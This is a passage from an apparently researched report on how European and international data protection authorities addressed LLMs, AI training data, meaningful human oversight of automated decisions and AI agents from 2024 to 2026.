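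In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which conflicts with the Hamburg view. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, two BfDI officials, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), quote the opinion's finding that there are realistic scenarios in which someone could infer information from a model. They say the opinion contradicts the claim that LLMs are always anonymous. However, the Board also lists circumstances in which a model may count as anonymous.

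The Berlin Group took no express position in its paper, which it adopted in June 2024, before either of these texts existed. But it recommended treating a model with the same care as its training data, because models can memorise that data. It also wrote that truly deleting data requires removing its influence from the model's parameters. That would make little sense if a model could never contain personal data, so the group seems closer to the Board than to Hamburg.

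### The BfDI's consultation

The BfDI (2025) held a public consultation on personal data in AI models from 10 July to the end of August 2025. The BfDI asked when an LLM could count as anonymous, how high the risk of extraction was, and how companies dealt with requests for access, correction and erasure. Specht-Riemenschneider said she wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations" and needed the help of providers and researchers to do so.

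In January 2026, Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results of their evaluation of 30 submissions, more than half of them from companies and business associations. Two thirds of the respondents wanted to judge a model's anonymity by the risk in each case. The rest were evenly split between those who considered models always anonymous and those who considered them never anonymous, with public bodies on both sides. 37% called the risk of data extraction real or high, and 27% called it low, some of them because they thought only data about public figures could be extracted. Another 9% held that the output was newly generated and therefore not personal data.

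Respondents agreed more on how to handle people's rights. About three quarters wanted to do this at the level of the whole system, through filters or by training the model to withhold personal data. One summary of this approach was that it treats the symptoms but is the only practical option at present. Only 4% considered unlearning usable. Some suggested deleting the data from the training text, which would at least keep the woman's phone number out of the next model.

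These figures show what is practicable for the respondents, many of whom would have to pay for anything more ambitious, but not what the GDPR requires. The officials' own description of the problem is more telling. They told their audience that AI models generally cannot be reliably and completely anonymised, and that a model contains personal data in abstract form. They also defined memorisation to include text that paraphrases the training data. These statements are hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view, though a staff presentation is not a formal decision by the BfDI.

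In July 2025, the BfDI (2025) told the Berlin Group's members that the European Data Protection Board had also commissioned a study on the BfDI's initiative. In it, the expert Kris Shrishak examined how AI developers can remove bias and give effect to people's rights at each stage of a system's life. The BfDI was also one of 32 European authorities that jointly reviewed the right to erasure in 2025. That review compared how organisations handle requests in general and was not specifically about AI.

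### Neurotechnology and the later meetings

The other subject from Rome led to the IWGDPT's *Working Paper on Emerging Neurotechnologies and data protection* (2025), published on 15 May 2025. Neurotechnologies are devices that connect the brain directly to a computer or an AI system. According to the BfDI's *Berlin Group presents working paper with recommendations on neurotechnologies* (2025), the group paid particular attention to consent and the protection of children, and made recommendations to legislators, regulators and developers. Specht-Riemenschneider expected that such devices could soon reach the mass market.

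The published accounts of the next three meetings mention no new paper devoted to AI. In Tbilisi in July 2025, the members discussed neurodata, 6G mobile networks and digital identity, according to Moldova's data protection authority, the NCPDP. In Montevideo in November, they adopted a paper on global opt-out signals, which a browser can send to every website to register its user's objection to certain uses of data. They also continued work on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones and can replace them in training. The German delegation reported a growing number of complaints about AI, according to *76. Posiedzenie Grupy Berlińskiej* (2026), an account by the Polish data protection authority, UODO.

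UODO hosted the next meeting in Warsaw on 24 and 25 June 2026 (UODO, 2026). The agenda included adopting a paper on 6G, and the members discussed synthetic data again. They also chose priorities for future work, including AI agents, deepfakes and the use of AI to monitor employees. UODO's president, Mirosław Wróblewski, praised the group for often identifying technological challenges before they are regulated or widely debated in public. This hardly applies to its work on LLMs, which it published two years after the release of ChatGPT.

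## Supervision, training data and AI agents in G7 and Global Privacy Assembly texts, 2024 to 2026

### The Rome statement and Germany's choice of AI supervisor

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk and obliges every member state to name supervisory authorities. When the G7 data protection authorities met in Rome that October, they dealt mainly with their own role in regulating AI, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner meets with G7 counterparts to advance global leadership* (2024). They set out their position in the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024) of 11 October, and adopted a second statement, on AI suitable for children.

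The data protection authorities argued that they already supervise much of AI because many AI technologies, including generative AI, process personal data. They added that their full independence is crucial to responsible governance, and that they can inform the public and enforce the law where appropriate. They called on policymakers and other regulators to recognise their "critical role", according to the meeting's communiqué, published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

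The German government was not persuaded, and its bill to implement the AI Act gave the main supervisory role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications, post, energy and railways. One good reason for this is that the AI Act is largely a product safety law, and a faulty AI component in a machine can injure someone without processing any personal data. The Network Agency also already deals with companies throughout Germany, whereas the BfDI supervises few private businesses. In addition, the BfDI already has a heavy workload. In its annual report for 2025, the *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), Specht-Riemenschneider counted almost 12,000 submissions from the public, up from about 7,800 in 2023. The formal complaints among them more than doubled to about 5,300.

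The argument from independence is stronger. The Network Agency falls under a federal ministry, whereas the GDPR forbids anyone to give a data protection authority instructions. This matters most when the state uses AI. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control and the courts, the AI Act requires member states to choose a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions, to supervise them. The EU's legislators thus accepted the argument for some uses of AI and left the rest to the member states.

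The data protection authorities still have a role in AI supervision after Germany's choice, because the GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act. An employer that screens job applicants with AI may have to answer to the Network Agency for the system and to its state's data protection authority for the applicants' data. The authorities' argument in Rome is a good case for this kind of shared supervision but a weaker one for giving them the lead, because it hardly applies to AI that processes no personal data.

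### What the Seoul resolution requires of training data

The Global Privacy Assembly met in Seoul from 15 to 19 September 2025 and adopted three resolutions, down from five the year before. Two are specifically about AI, and the third is about digital education. The Future of Privacy Forum noted how much the Assembly had narrowed its focus to AI.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular task). The members want developers to use personal data only if they obtained it lawfully and comply with eight principles, which largely match the nine in the members' 2023 resolution on generative AI.

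Suppose a telephone company wants to fine-tune a support chatbot on ten years of emails that customers wrote to have a bill corrected or a line repaired. The company would have to show that training a chatbot is compatible with that purpose, get the customers' consent, or point to a law that authorises the new use. It would also have to consider whether it could train the chatbot without personal data, or at least remove names and account numbers first. It would soon have to explain clearly to the customers which data it used, where they came from, how long it would keep them and who else would receive them.

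After training, the company would still have to test the chatbot's answers for accuracy and protect the model against attempts to extract the emails, since models can memorise passages from their training data. It would have to document these steps, for example in an impact assessment. Customers could ask to see or delete their data, or object to its use, where the law gives them these rights.

Most of this follows from the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls the eight principles "familiar". The most important change from 2023 concerns scraped data. The members added that the lawfulness of using publicly available data "must always be assessed" in light of people's reasonable expectations of privacy, which helps people who wrote forum posts years ago.

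But the members did not conclude that scraping such posts is unlawful, and they again did not say which legal basis would be sufficient. They objected to "indiscriminate and large scale" collection without an appropriate basis, so a developer can still argue that its collection is selective.

The members also expressed concern about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of an existing one. Personal data that the first model has memorised can end up in the second. The people concerned would then have to deal with a company that never collected their data from them directly. The members did not explain how these people would find out that the second model contains their data.

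The members wanted datasets to be complete and representative, but also as small as the purpose allows, and these two principles can conflict. If few of the telephone company's emails come from older customers, the chatbot may serve them badly, and the obvious remedy is to collect more data about them. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The members left developers to find the balance.

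They also committed to coordinating enforcement on generative AI so that developers face a consistent standard, sharing information on their cases, and promoting the principles in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. They noted in the same text that they have "constrained resources" compared with the developers. This gives them reason to divide up the work, but it also makes it doubtful that they will investigate many models.

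### When human oversight is meaningful

The second resolution on AI, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), addresses a possible way around the limits that the GDPR and some other laws set on fully automated decisions. An organisation could have an employee click "approve" on every machine decision. The members state that a decision still counts as fully automated if the human oversight is not sufficient and meaningful.

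They distinguished oversight, which runs through the whole decision-making process, from review, which comes after a decision and lets the person affected put their case. Review alone is not enough, because oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if a person can get help only after suffering the consequences.

A caseworker in a job centre might use software that recommends whether to cut a person's benefits. If she approves 98% of its recommendations, that rate alone proves little about whether she has automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she could reach 98% by rejecting exactly those 20, which would be perfect oversight. She could also reach it by rejecting 20 at random, which would on average let through more than 19 of the 20 errors.

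The members listed six considerations that can help to tell the two cases apart:

| Consideration | What to ask about the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Agency | Can she reject a recommendation without fear of trouble at work? |
| Clarity of role | Does she know whether she is checking a decision, accepting or changing a recommendation, or using it as one input among many? |
| Knowledge and expertise | Does she understand benefits cases, the software's weaknesses and her own automation bias? |
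| Resources | Does she have enough time, the relevant information and colleagues she can consult? |
| Timing and effectiveness | Does she see the case before the job centre cuts the payment? |
| Evaluation and accountability | Does the job centre judge her by her diligence, and take responsibility for the decision itself? |

The answers may settle the matter without any statistics. If she has to handle 200 cases in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a file. In that case, her oversight is not meaningful, however competent she is.

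If her working conditions are good, the job centre can test her with planted errors, which the members call "secret shopping". It could slip 50 wrong recommendations into her caseload without letting any of them take effect. If she catches 45, her high approval rate probably means the software is good, but if she catches three, she is approving recommendations without really checking them. The test works only if someone else has established the right answers, which can be difficult where the law leaves room for judgement. The members don't set a pass mark.

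The resolution has other weak points. The members want overseers to document their decisions, "particularly" when they reject the machine's decision. Those records help an organisation find patterns in the software's errors, but they also make rejecting a decision more work than approving it, which encourages the habit the members want to prevent. The job centre could avoid this by also asking for written reasons in a random sample of approvals. The resolution also says that "some or all" of the six considerations may matter in a given case, so an organisation that satisfies four of them cannot be sure whether that is enough.

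The members did not regard human oversight as an adequate remedy for a badly designed system. They recognised that people cannot check every decision when a system makes too many too quickly, and suggested analysing samples in such cases. They also suggested designing systems to flag decisions above a certain level of risk, so that a person has to intervene before those decisions take effect.

The BfDI could do more in Germany on this subject than on any other in the Seoul texts, because it supervises job centres and other federal bodies. Specht-Riemenschneider wrote in the annual report that the BfDI had also issued a guide to the use of AI in federal authorities, based on its consultation on AI models.

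### The BfDI's part in Seoul

The BfDI sponsored neither AI resolution in Seoul. The Australian authority proposed the one on training data, with fifteen co-sponsors. The Canadian authority proposed the one on human oversight on behalf of the Global Privacy Assembly's AI working group, with thirteen co-sponsors. The French, Belgian, Irish and Bulgarian authorities and the EDPS co-sponsored both. A year earlier, the BfDI and the EDPS were the two main sponsors of the Assembly's *Resolution on Data Free Flow with Trust* (2024). The only recorded abstention in Seoul was by the US Federal Trade Commission, so the BfDI's absence from the sponsor lists does not indicate disagreement.

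The BfDI signed a separate joint declaration in Seoul, through its deputy commissioner. Twenty authorities signed it, including those of South Korea, France and Australia. They undertook to clarify the legal bases for using data in AI, improve security, monitor AI's effects on society, reduce legal uncertainty for innovators and cooperate more closely, according to CADE's *Twenty data protection authorities commit to trustworthy data governance for AI*. The declaration only states intentions, and the authorities cannot pass laws, so the BfDI's description of it as an "agreement to regulate AI" overstates it. The commitment on legal bases addresses a question that the resolutions had left open.

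The BfDI and the host, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, also led the first meeting of a "Network of Networks", where regional associations of authorities from Europe, Africa, Latin America and Asia began to exchange experience. This could help smaller authorities that cannot follow every new technology themselves. The BfDI announced no decisions from the meeting.

### The G7 authorities from Ottawa to Paris

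The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities said less about AI in Ottawa than they had in Tokyo and Rome. At their roundtable there on 18 and 19 June 2025, they adopted a statement on responsible innovation and children's privacy, in which they called on developers to build in privacy from the outset, according to CADE's *G7 privacy authorities reaffirm commitment to data protection and responsible innovation*. In their communiqué, they offered to support the G7 leaders, who had just committed to adopting AI faster in the public sector and helping smaller companies adopt it.

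The G7 data protection authorities discussed AI agents at a virtual meeting on 9 and 10 December 2025. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools and data sources, with limited human direction. In their action plan for 2026, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) named agents, smart glasses and cybersecurity as subjects for "horizon-scanning" that might warrant further cooperation. *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025), by the news service MLex, summarised a BfDI statement on the meeting more strongly, as a commitment to "joint projects" on these subjects. The plan contains no joint project on them and sets no deadline for a text.

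The BfDI worked mainly on data flows in the G7 and left the lead on AI to others. It led the working group on Data Free Flow with Trust together with the British authority, which also led the group on emerging technologies, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne concludes G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable* (2025). This continued the work on transfer tools that the BfDI had taken up in Bonn. The December meeting adopted a position paper on data flows.

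CNIL hosted the next roundtable in Paris on 25 and 26 June 2026. The authorities discussed AI agents but adopted no joint text on them. In their communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) named four possible problems: the agents' considerable autonomy, an increasingly complex supply chain, automated decisions and less human intervention. They promised only to continue sharing information.

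Suppose a patient asks an AI agent to arrange a doctor's appointment. The agent reads her calendar and emails, finds a practice, and passes on her symptoms through an online booking service. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and a third may run the booking service. If her symptoms reach the wrong practice, each company can blame the others. She could insist on approving every step, but would soon do so as automatically as the caseworker. It would be more sensible for the agent to seek her approval only before risky steps, such as sending health data. This resembles the mandatory intervention that the GPA's members had suggested in Seoul, although they were writing about decisions by organisations rather than personal assistants.

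Smart glasses can record bystanders without their knowledge. In Paris, the participants discussed the glasses' benefits and the risk of general surveillance. CNIL had compiled a compendium of the authorities' approaches to the glasses, which is a document of the French presidency, not a joint position. The participants did adopt a statement on privacy-protecting age checks and a paper on connected home devices and children, according to CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026).

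They also discussed deepfakes, realistic but fake images or recordings of people, and particularly intimate images that users create with AI without the consent of the person shown. They only noted what some authorities had done, such as taking enforcement action and reminding developers of their legal duties. Japan's authority had set up a repository of the participants' public enforcement cases, so an authority investigating an AI company can look up what its counterparts have already decided.

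The United States will host the roundtable in 2027, and the Federal Trade Commission will chair it. The Commission abstained on the Seoul resolutions, so a detailed joint text on AI may be less likely. But it joined the Paris communiqué and helps lead the G7 authorities' working group on enforcement.

### Brussels and the new commissioner

The GPA's members adopted a resolution on agentic AI at their conference in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, according to CNIL's *AI and Education*. They also adopted resolutions on AI in education, privacy-enhancing technologies, and data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing.

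The resolution on education, a field in which CNIL chairs the GPA's working group, has eleven principles. The first makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration. Others cover a legal basis with strict limits on purpose, impact assessments, limits on how long data are kept, and rules for automated decisions. Another covers procurement and contracts for data processing, which matters because schools usually buy their AI tools and have most influence over a supplier before they sign. The members also called for a legal framework for AI in schools and committed to developing further guidelines.

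Neither CNIL's account nor the Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026), which describes several of the conference's panels, mentions a contribution by the BfDI. Its new head, the law professor Moritz Hennemann, had taken office at the end of September, less than two months before the conference. The Bundestag had elected him in June 2026 on the proposal of the Christian Democrats' parliamentary group. He succeeded Specht-Riemenschneider, who gave up the post for health reasons.

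Hennemann named his priorities at his first press conference as commissioner, on 6 October, as digital sovereignty, modernising the state and early attention to leaps in technology, according to Dachwitz's *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (2026). He wanted his supervision to be not particularly strict or lax. He considered the planned transfer of business supervision to the BfDI "expedient" if his office received the staff for it.

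Hennemann also welcomed the debate on reforming the GDPR. He wanted the regulation to be easier to understand and apply, and hoped the reform would remove legal uncertainty about AI training. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the Seoul resolutions had not addressed simplifying data protection law. If EU legislators settle the legal basis for training, their rules will bind developers in Europe, and the GPA's members will have to decide whether to recommend the same approach to the rest of the world.
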